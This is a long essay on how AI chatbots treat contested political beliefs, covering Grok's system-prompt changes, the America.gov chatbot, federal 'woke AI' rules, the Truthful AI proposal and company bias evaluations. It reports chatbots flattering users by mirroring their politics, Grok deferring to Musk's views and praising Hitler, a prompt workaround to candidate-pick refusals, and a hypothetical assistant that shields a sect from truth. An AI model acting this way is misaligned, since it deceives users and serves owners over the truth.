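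Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, volunteers requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Something other than Grok may have caused the shortfall, but Grok's convenience is a plausible explanation. Wack and Warren found that Grok typically answered in 59 seconds, while the typical approved note appeared more than seven hours after the first request to Grok.

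### How people see chatbots' politics

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked Americans to judge how language models answered questions on contentious political topics. Both Republicans and Democrats thought the answers leaned left (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The Democrats' view is more informative because partisans often think neutral coverage is biased against them, which could explain why Republicans saw a slant but not why Democrats saw one in their own favour. Many of the models could give more neutral answers when instructed to, and more people trusted those answers.

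*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (May 2026), a larger study, found much the same. In it, 7,434 people gave 208,152 ratings of how eight sets of AI answers dealt with 200 questions from Reddit users. For every model except Grok, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on some issues and conservatives more on others. On a few issues, conservatives approved of most models' answers more than liberals did.

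Approval ratings don't show which answers were accurate. If one side is more often wrong about the facts on some issue, a truthful AI will please that side less, and it would have to give less truthful answers to even out the ratings. But many of the political questions people ask are about values, and on those questions a lopsided approval rate is a reasonable sign that the model is taking sides.

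The study also found that people approved much less of answers to emotionally or politically charged questions than of answers to neutral questions on the same issue. The people most invested in an argument may therefore be the hardest for a chatbot to satisfy, even before it corrects them.

*Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that only 8% of Americans in an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey said they used chatbots for election information. Many of the other 92% must be going by reputation when they tell a pollster whether they trust a chatbot on politics. Polls on trust by party may therefore reflect people's opinions of Elon Musk and Sam Altman more than any experience of being corrected by a chatbot.

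### Some of the distrust is deserved

People who suspect chatbots of taking sides have some evidence. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

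These percentages don't measure how strongly the models lean. A model with a slight but consistent preference would name the same party nearly every time, as would a model with a strong one. OpenAI also objected that Convovo had used its developer interface, and that ordinary ChatGPT users would not get these recommendations. Сизов reports that the consumer apps did refuse to choose, but that Convovo's head, Tapan Parikh, found that simple prompts could get around the refusal and produce largely the same picks.

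Chatbots can cite slanted sources without the user noticing. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. Almost half (48.2%) cited a partisan website made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified the site as partisan. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells labels for this problem. The company therefore has a commercial interest in people worrying about it, though its count could still be right.

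Forum AI had experts judge more than 12,500 answers from four popular chatbots. It found material flaws in 90% of the answers about the midterms, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter whose author is one of Forum AI's experts. Flaws included factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations of foreign state media. A correct answer that cited foreign state media could therefore count as flawed, so the figure doesn't show that chatbots are wrong about elections nine times out of ten.

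Tests of plain factual accuracy give a mixed picture:

- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news in January, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.
- Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims even after it had published corrections of them. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it describes answers that changed from one day to the next.
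- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of them and did better than search engines.
- Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the website PolitiFact had rated. They were unreliable unless the researchers supplied them with good evidence.

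Breaking news is especially hard for chatbots to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers.

NewsGuard's January test and NPR's test both used only false stories, so they measured how often a chatbot fails to correct people who need it. Resentment is more likely to come from the opposite mistake, when a chatbot tells someone that a true claim is false. Wack and Warren roughly estimated how often Grok does this by having Perplexity check claims that Grok had called false. Perplexity reached a verdict on 178 of these claims and judged 36 of them (20%) accurate. Perplexity makes mistakes too, so the true rate could be higher or lower. If it is anywhere near 20%, many of the people who swear at Grok are right about the facts,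 and researchers will need to check Grok's verdict in each case before they count an angry reply as resentment of the truth.

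## What owners, governments and markets do when an AI contradicts a group

Users who dislike a chatbot's answer can complain or leave, but an owner or a government can change what the chatbot tells everyone, and since 2025 some have tried to.

The evidence about this consists of individual cases, which can show that something is possible and, if somebody saved the answers before and after, what changed. They can't show how common such changes are, because journalists tend to write about owners who get angry over an answer rather than those who ignore it. They also seldom show why an answer changed, since outsiders rarely see a company's logs or internal messages.

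### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that uses official government sources to answer questions. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok. Reporters immediately asked it about things Trump says, and many of the answers contradicted him.

*Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports several answers in which the site's chatbot contradicted Trump. The chatbot said that official sources did not show that fraud had changed the 2020 result, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. It attributed recent warming largely to greenhouse gas emissions, and it called the department based in the Pentagon the Department of Defense, a name Trump had tried to replace. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the chatbot began replying that it couldn't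 answer "political questions", including questions about the 2020 election and whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The chatbot's refusals came and went over the next day. On the morning of the launch, it answered that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025, contrary to Trump's claim. It declined the same question that afternoon but was answering such questions again by evening (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at about 9:15 the next morning it refused to tell Lotz who had won in 2020, while it told a colleague of hers in Arkansas that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. That same day it rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever (The Straits Times, 2026, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*). By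 the time Lotz published her article that afternoon, the chatbot was giving her its original answers again.

The headline on Weissert's report blames the White House for the refusals. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. An election question may be near the model's limit on political topics, so the model answers it one time and refuses the next. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and the site may reuse stored answers for up to two hours.

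These explanations fit Wednesday's mixture of answers quite well. They fit less well with Tuesday, when the chatbot answered several touchy questions and then began refusing during the president's speech. If it had been refusing such questions at random half the time, it would have had only a 1 in 16 chance of answering all four of Weissert's examples. Someone probably changed the settings on Tuesday. But an engineer who wanted to keep a benefits website out of politics might have done that without being ordered to, and the quick return of the original answers is evidence against a firm decision to suppress them.

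Suppressing these corrections would also have been awkward, because a chatbot built to look up official statistics will contradict any politician whose claims don't match them. Its operators would have to stop it from reporting grocery prices to keep it from disputing Trump's claims about them.

Democrats enjoyed this, and Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration." Seeing opponents celebrate a correction gives a leader a reason for annoyance that most users don't have, because their corrections happen in private chats.

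### Musk's complaints and Grok's answers

The changes to Grok are better documented, partly because its maker, xAI, has published some of its system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user's first message.

In June 2025 a user on X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk called the answer a "major fail" (The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'*), accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, it stood by its answer and cited 91 deaths from right-wing violence and 19 from left-wing violence, Gizmodo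 reports.

According to Czopek (2025), xAI updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, directing it to be willing to make "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that some media were biased. Fortune (2025) describes an answer from those days in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The *New York Times* then tested the effect of the instructions by putting 41 political questions from a survey organisation to Grok through xAI's developer interface, using the system prompts from different dates. Two of the comparisons in the table below come from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The third, about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, comes from WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

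| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | 16 May 2025: can't say "without neutral statistics" | After the 6 July prompt: the left, by number of incidents |
| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | 11 July: two |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates, after Musk promised to fix the answer "by morning" |

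Only the first of these is a plain matter of fact, and there the new instructions replaced an evasive answer with a wrong one. People can reasonably disagree about whether falling birth rates are a bigger threat than misinformation, so in that case Musk replaced one opinion with another.

The instructions also changed Grok's answers imprecisely. By 11 July more than half of its answers had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the *Times* passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. In early July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect, then restored it on 15 July. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that the new Grok 4 often looked up Musk's views before answering. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study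 of system prompts, reproduces a line that xAI added on 12 July, telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Within about ten days, xAI had changed Grok to address Musk's complaints and had also told it not to rely on his opinions.

Grok was still changing a year later. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used scripted users who chatted with an assistant about abortion, revealed their views over several messages, and then asked whether abortion should be legal. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), though only one of them scored the comparison of two Grok releases. In February 2026, Grok 3 usually declined to take a side. When it did take one, its answers roughly matched the user's views, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative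 ones. By July, Grok 4.3 gave strongly liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7 but still agreed with conservatives.

If refusals count as a neutral 5, the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72, so a simple bias score would have hidden most of the change. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change, although its direction matches what Musk has said he wants.

Musk still doesn't fully control Grok's answers. In November 2026 he replied to a post by an account that had written that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment". *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that when another user asked Grok whether Musk was talking to a Nazi account, Grok answered "Yes" and added that he had done so several times before. Earlier in the same exchange, when Musk asked about the account's meme on the slave trade, Grok had rated it "mostly accurate".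 An owner seems able to shift a chatbot's average answer quite easily, but can't anticipate every question that might embarrass him.

### The federal rules on "woke AI"

Trump signed an order on 23 July 2025 called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for language models that the government buys. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

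That December, White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order (Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Companies that want federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies, and the rules exempt some models, such as those a contractor uses only incidentally for its own administration (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). The rules lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them (Digital Policy Alert). They don't apply to the products the public uses, but a company that sells one model to everybody may prefer to change it for everyone rather than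 keep a separate government version.

Supporters of the order have evidence for their complaint. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them. Timoneda mentions an audit in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a political questionnaire, and Americans of both parties see a left-wing slant in chatbots' answers. But the size of the lean depends on the test. In another study Timoneda cites, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

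Hickok (2026) argues that the rules let vendors evaluate themselves and subject existing contracts to little scrutiny. Timoneda's results strengthen the objection to self-evaluation, because an assistant that refuses to answer anyone and one that flatters each side in turn can both average 5 out of 10 on abortion. A vendor could report either as perfectly neutral.

A deeper problem is that the principles can conflict. Many Republicans regard "Biden won in 2020" as a partisan statement. Under the first principle a federal chatbot should make it, but an official who dislikes the answer could appeal to the second to have it removed. America.gov gave and withheld that answer within a single day, and its operators could have cited the order to defend either decision. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which gives people on the left little assurance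 that officials will police slants in both directions.

### Distrust on the left

People on the left have their own reasons to distrust AI companies. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated $25 million to a political fund supporting Trump, and that the immigration agency ICE used a GPT-4-based tool to screen job applicants.

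The campaign was not about anything ChatGPT had told its users, so it offers little evidence on whether left-wing users resent correction. It does fit the view that people treat a chatbot as a proxy for whoever owns it. It also resembles the partisan warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which made ChatGPT's arguments less persuasive to both Democrats and Republicans.

Grok has the same problem, but more severely. After July 2025, a liberal who dismissed a correction from Grok had dated, published evidence that its owner, Elon Musk, had changed its answers to suit himself. Dismissing Grok's corrections on subjects Musk cares about is sensible, even when they happen to be right.

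### Will people sort themselves among partisan assistants?

If people dislike hearing unwelcome facts from the other side's AI, each side may end up with its own. Most liberals and most conservatives pick the chatbot that leans their way when offered a choice, so the demand seems to exist. Such chatbots are also easy to make, since a few lines of instructions were enough to shift Grok's answers. xAI's leaders advertised Grok from the start as an alternative to "woke" assistants, and Musk has added Grokipedia, an AI-edited rival to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares the two encyclopedias' articles on members of Congress and the British Parliament, and finds that Grokipedia tends to cite a smaller share of high-quality sources.

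But an AI with a partisan owner won't necessarily give partisan verdicts. Republicans on X use Grok more than Democrats do, and Grok still rates many Republicans' posts as inaccurate.

Sorting may also happen without anyone switching products. Timoneda tested six assistants in 7,500 conversations and found that several gave different users different answers on abortion. GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strong liberals and 4.8 with strong conservatives. DeepSeek's model took a side much less often, but its answers ranged from 8.2 down to 0.1. Two neighbours could use the same assistant, form opposite impressions of its politics, and have no reason to compare its answers.

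### Will developers soften the answers?

In Timoneda's account, a developer can have its AI answer directly, agree with each user, or refuse to answer. Opponents can quote a direct answer as the company's position. An agreeable answer avoids that but looks like manipulation once people notice that others got a different one. Refusing is safe but makes the product less useful. Since users prefer flattery and can easily leave, companies might drift towards agreeable answers and refusals on anything that matters to a group.

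On abortion, five of the six assistants refused to take a position at least three quarters of the time, and Google's Gemma refused every time. All six readily gave an opinion on pineapple on pizza, usually the same as the user's, so they can take sides on trivial questions.

Most of the models did not soften their answers on climate change for sceptics. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost identical answers, within two tenths of a point on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, and kept to those answers when users pressed them. Gemma did the same when it answered, but it avoided taking a position with sceptics roughly half the time. Grok did soften its answers, scoring 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.8 with strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright.

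These results are mildly reassuring. An AI that declines to say whether abortion should be legal isn't being untruthful, because the question is mainly about values. On factual questions, which are the main concern, the most common policy in 2026 was to give everyone the same answer. However, the scripted users never threatened to cancel a subscription, and it may be easier to give everyone the same answer about climate change than about a claim on which a government has staked its legitimacy.

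### Will accurate systems win?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study how society should prepare for advanced AI, expect selection to favour honest models. One reason is that people use assistants for much more than politics. Someone who relies on one for contracts, code or medical questions needs it to be right, and will notice when it isn't. If honesty is a general trait of a model, people who choose a reliable assistant for their work also get one that is truthful about politics.

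Suppose Victor asks 200 questions a month, two of which touch a contested group belief. A truthful assistant gets 95% of the other 198 right, and a flattering rival gets 90% right. Switching to the rival would spare him two unwelcome corrections but give him about ten extra mistakes, so it would be worthwhile only if he minded a correction roughly five times as much as a mistake. But if the rival is the same model with a few added instructions, and is just as good at everything else, he would get no extra mistakes, and even slight irritation at being corrected would be enough reason to switch.

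So the argument depends on whether a developer can slant a few answers without making the rest worse. Grok's history suggests that this is hard with crude instructions, since an attempt to make it less "woke" led it to praise Hitler. Grok's answers on gun control also followed what users had told it about abortion, though no other system's did. Training models to be warm also makes them less accurate on unrelated questions. But most of the assistants Timoneda tested agreed with users about pizza and stayed firm on climate change, so developers can evidently limit some kinds of accommodation to chosen topics. As developers gain more control, the fact that honesty is a general trait will protect it less.

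xAI has already split its product in a telling way. The *Times* found that the version sold to businesses, which ran without the political instructions, gave more neutral answers than the public version on X. Customers who might lose money from a wrong answer got the plainer model. Contested group beliefs are mostly ones on which an individual loses nothing by being wrong, which is why Kahan expects people to defend them. Market selection is therefore likely to improve answers about medicines and tax returns well before it improves answers about who won an election.

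### AI that shields a community

A community could also use AI to keep corrections out, so that its members never talk to a truthful AI they might resent. For example, the leaders of a sect could give every member an assistant that leaves evolution out of children's homework help, omits news stories that embarrass the leadership, and teaches members to rebut outsiders' arguments before they hear them. If a member confided a doubt late at night, the assistant would answer patiently for as long as they liked.

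Each step looks feasible. AI-written prebunking reduced belief in election rumours in Linegar's trial, and the same technique could also be used against true claims. Chatbots that are allowed to lie can raise belief in conspiracy theories about as well as they can lower it.

The hypothetical sect's leaders would have difficulty keeping members away from other assistants, which members can easily consult in secret. A state can do more. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that endangers national unity, as Timoneda notes. Even without a sect or a ban, people can get different answers depending on the language they use. In an earlier study that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English.

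### Users or leaders?

In the best-documented cases, the pressure came from powerful people. When Musk complained about Grok's answers, changes followed, sometimes within days. America.gov contradicted Trump, and the federal rules came from his order. Ordinary users seem much calmer. They appear to abuse Grok only rarely, and people who argued with chatbots in experiments seldom came away hostile.

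Users played some part. Conservatives had accused Grok of favouring liberals before Musk took up the complaint about political violence, and he did so in response to a user's criticism. He may have been voicing a grievance his followers already held, or teaching them to hold it. The cases don't show which, and they somewhat exaggerate the role of leaders because a billionaire's complaints get more news coverage than users' cancelled subscriptions.

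Still, a president who has told crowds that grocery prices fell can't change his mind in private as easily as a voter can, and his opponents will circulate a chatbot's answer that prices rose. This gives leaders a motive to attack a truthful AI even if their followers would have accepted its answer. Such attacks, like the partisan warnings, may make followers harder to persuade.

Researchers could learn more by tracking unwelcome answers that no leader noticed. If companies change those as often as the ones that leaders such as Musk or Trump complain about, ordinary users are probably driving the changes. Researchers would need to save the answers before companies change them. Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because he had kept the February conversations, and Grok 3 is no longer available.

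## How a truthful AI should handle contested group beliefs

Owners and governments can pressure a company to change its chatbot's answers, so a company that wants to keep those answers accurate needs a standard it can cite when someone powerful complains. The most detailed proposal, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), came out a year before ChatGPT and sets out what such a standard could require and who might enforce it.

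### What counts as truthful

Evans and colleagues call an AI honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it asserts only what is true. They prefer to aim for truthfulness, partly because it is very hard to check what an AI believes, whereas a judge can compare its statements with the world. A rule that required only honesty would also let an owner train a chatbot to believe that tax cuts pay for themselves, and the chatbot could then misinform people without breaking the rule.

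No AI is right every time, so the proposed rule prohibits "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI of the day could have recognised as such. Judges would first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known by the time they judge it, and then ask whether other AI systems built for similar work would have avoided it. If a government revises its revenue figures in March, a chatbot that quoted the old ones in February was wrong but not negligent. Motive doesn't matter, so a sales chatbot that overstates how much ultraviolet light a hat blocks is negligent if most others would have described the hat correctly.

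They also want penalties to rise steeply with how wrong a statement is. One way is to give each statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1 and measure its falsity as

(1 − accuracy)^*a*

where a higher *a* puts more weight on the worst falsehoods. If *a* is 1, four statements that each score 0.75 add up to 1, the same as one complete falsehood. If *a* is 4, the four together come to about 0.016, while the complete falsehood still counts as 1. This matters for contested group beliefs because many of them are partly right, and a standard that punished every exaggeration would have judges intervening in most political arguments.

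For questions with no agreed answer, Evans and colleagues suggest that judges penalise overconfidence. A flat statement that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment would count as negligent, but the same view would pass if the AI added that many people read the evidence differently. Even "the Earth is flat" could pass if the AI presented it as tentative and mentioned that almost every scientist disagrees. This standard allows for the possibility that the consensus is wrong. It could also lead AIs to overload every answer with caveats, but Evans and colleagues expect developers to avoid this because it would irritate users.

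The rule has a large gap because an AI can obey it by staying silent or by misleading people with true statements. The proposed remedy is for users to ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their mind, which a truthful AI would have to answer accurately. But this helps a suspicious user like Victor more than a contented one, who has no reason to ask.

### Who would decide what is false

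Evans and colleagues imagine certifiers who test AI systems before release and adjudicators who investigate complaints afterwards. Companies could set up these bodies themselves, or governments could require them by law. The judges might be a panel of experts, a large decentralised group like Wikipedia's editors, a prediction market (in which people bet on the answer), or other AI systems. Cheap software could check most statements, leaving the judges time to investigate doubtful ones properly and publish their reasons.

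A body with the power to declare statements false could end up enforcing a party line, because a governing party would have a strong incentive to appoint its friends. This could be worse than having no judges, since people who are now wary of chatbots might trust a certified one.

Biased judges could favor one side by choosing whose statements to investigate and how literally to read them, without calling a true statement false. Suppose one chatbot says that nobody at a Republican rally carried a gun, another says the same about a Democratic rally, and a few people at each rally did carry guns. The judges could read one statement strictly and rule it false, but read the other loosely and accept it as approximately true.

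Evans and colleagues take this danger seriously, and parts of their design address it. They want rules that catch gross falsehoods without forcing AI systems to agree with one another. Judges would treat many of their verdicts as provisional and keep re-examining them. One group could weight each reading of a statement by how likely listeners are to take it that way, and a separate group could then check whether the statement was true. That would deal with the rally problem fairly well.

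These safeguards work better for questions like the shape of the Earth than for contested group beliefs. Partisans disagree about both the answer to a question and whether it is settled, so they would also disagree about which statements need a caveat. Captured judges could require every chatbot to add that many Americans doubt Biden's victory in 2020. The caveat would be true, and the judges could say they had not suppressed anything.

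Chatbots that nobody judges still aren't neutral, because their owners decide what they tell people, as Musk did with Grok. Several competing certifiers would probably be safer than a single official one. A party is more likely to capture at least one of five certifiers than to capture a single one, but the other four would keep publishing verdicts, which would show how the captured certifier's verdicts differed. The drawback is that each party might trust only its own certifier.

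### Four kinds of claim

A chatbot barred from stating negligent falsehoods can still answer in several ways, and the best one depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What usually works best |
|---|---|---|
| Fact with strong evidence | Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election | State the evidence plainly |
| Fact on which experts divide | A higher minimum wage costs jobs | Report which experts believe what, and why |
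| Value judgement | Taxes should be lower | Present both sides |
| Article of faith or identity | Consecrated bread becomes the body of Christ | Report who believes what |

Evans and colleagues consider a question straightforward to settle if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree on the answer. This is a sensible test of strong evidence because it doesn't depend on how many other people disagree. By this test, the result of the 2020 election is settled, although many Republicans dispute it.

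No test could settle the Catholic claim that consecrated bread becomes the body of Christ, because the doctrine accepts that the bread's taste, appearance and chemistry stay the same. Many other religious claims can be tested. Some people believe as a matter of faith that the Earth is 6,000 years old, but geologists can measure the age of rocks, and the results are strong evidence against that belief. If a chatbot treated the age of the Earth as a question beyond evidence, any group could protect a belief from correction by calling it sacred.

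Some statements combine a factual claim with a policy view, such as "Immigrants are dangerous and we should let in fewer". A chatbot can answer the factual part plainly without taking a side on the policy.

### Four ways to answer

Stating the evidence plainly is the most accurate policy when the evidence is strong. It treats groups equally by holding their claims to the same standard, though one group may then receive more corrections than another. The loss of trust looks modest, since people in the conspiracy experiments rated a debunking chatbot as less collaborative but no more biased. The policy goes wrong when a chatbot sounds surer than the evidence allows, or gives one accurate figure and omits another that would change the user's conclusion.

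An AI contradicts nobody if it only reports who believes what, and this is the natural way to describe a faith to an outsider. On a settled fact, it can mislead badly. "Most Democrats believe Biden won in 2020, while many Republicans doubt it" is accurate, but it omits that he won. It also reminds Republicans which answer their friends expect, which Kahan's theory suggests would make them harder to persuade. Reporting beliefs works better with expert opinion. Evans and colleagues suggest that an AI could report every survey of economists on the minimum wage, which would give users some evidence.

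When a dispute is about values, presenting both sides is fair to each group and lets users make up their own minds. But if a chatbot does this with every dispute, users can't learn from the balance which side is right about the facts. Suppose Victor is 80% sure that tax cuts pay for themselves, and he knows the chatbot would present both sides equally whether or not they do. By Bayes' rule, he should stay 80% sure unless one of the arguments sways him. Giving weak evidence as much space as strong evidence may also leave him thinking that experts are evenly divided.

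Declining to answer avoids false statements and looks even-handed because nobody gets an answer. But it leaves false beliefs uncorrected and withholds information from people who sincerely want to know.

Selective refusals can also give the answer away. Suppose that a government chatbot declines 10% of questions about the president's true claims and 50% of questions about his false ones. Someone who knows this, and is 80% sure of a claim, should become less sure of it after a refusal:

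(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 44%

Most users won't know the pattern, though some may suspect one after America.gov's intermittent refusals. Declining is most defensible when someone asks for the chatbot's own opinion on a question of values, since it can withhold that opinion and still explain the arguments.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, sorts questions in much the same way. The models should answer factual questions from the best evidence and give context on most moral questions without taking a stance, though they should plainly call genocide and slavery wrong. The *Model Spec* also rules out "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. It counts avoiding a topic just because it is controversial as pursuing an agenda, and withholding information that would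 materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission. A ChatGPT that refused to tell users who won the 2020 US presidential election would break both of these rules.

Under the same edition, the model should not try to persuade people unless they ask. A user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should get an argument for taxes. This fits the survey evidence that people feel more threatened by a campaign meant to persuade them than by one that offers information.

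However, businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can change the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model should then argue against affirmative action when a user asks for its view, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it does not want other companies' customisation to introduce bias. The rules therefore wouldn't stop someone from building a partisan assistant on a neutral model, though OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deliberate deception.

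OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Objectivity remains the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. If the model follows this, a user who has mentioned voting Republican should get the same facts about tax cuts as anyone else.

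OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious weakness here because many contested group beliefs are difficult cases, and an example about rent control is much harder to write than one about the shape of the Earth.

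*Claude's Constitution* describes the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. A model with good character might handle unforeseen questions better, but outsiders can more easily check whether a model has broken a rule.

Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic wants Claude to treat competing political viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Anthropic also doesn't want people to see Claude as conservative or liberal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*. Claude can control how deeply it engages with a view, but it has less control over whether people see it as partisan, especially when one party makes more false claims than the other.

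The Decoder suspects that Anthropic is bending to political pressure, because Anthropic's training can reward statements about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". That would be good evidence of political bias only if Anthropic didn't also reward comparable statements about liberal values.

### How the companies test for even-handedness

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. For example, the charged liberal question about the border is why America funds "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes the country as "being invaded".

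GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several legitimate sides
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

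OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, and web search is how slanted local news sites get into chatbots' answers.

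Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never really defines bias, and that several of the five faults concern the model's behaviour towards the user. This is a fair point, since amplifying a user's anger is closer to sycophancy than to a fixed political slant. But a sycophantic chatbot can give each party the answers it wants, so the test still measures something a truthful AI should avoid.

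Anthropic tests pairs of responses to requests from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it. A model does well if it engages equally with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, The Decoder reports. Gaps that small don't justify much confidence about which of the three is fairest. (These results and OpenAI's date from autumn 2025, and newer models have since come out.)

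The grader was a Claude model, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair is even-handed depends on how much a polite evasion should count against a model, and a score out of 100 doesn't show how the grader made that judgement.

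Neither company's headline score measures whether the answers are true. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and fill both with false statistics. OpenAI's exception for factual disagreement is useful because it means the model shouldn't lose marks for correcting someone. But before scoring an answer, the grader has to separate facts from values and decide whether the question has several legitimate sides. If it mistakes a settled fact for an open question, it will mark the accurate answer as one-sided.

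### How to word a correction

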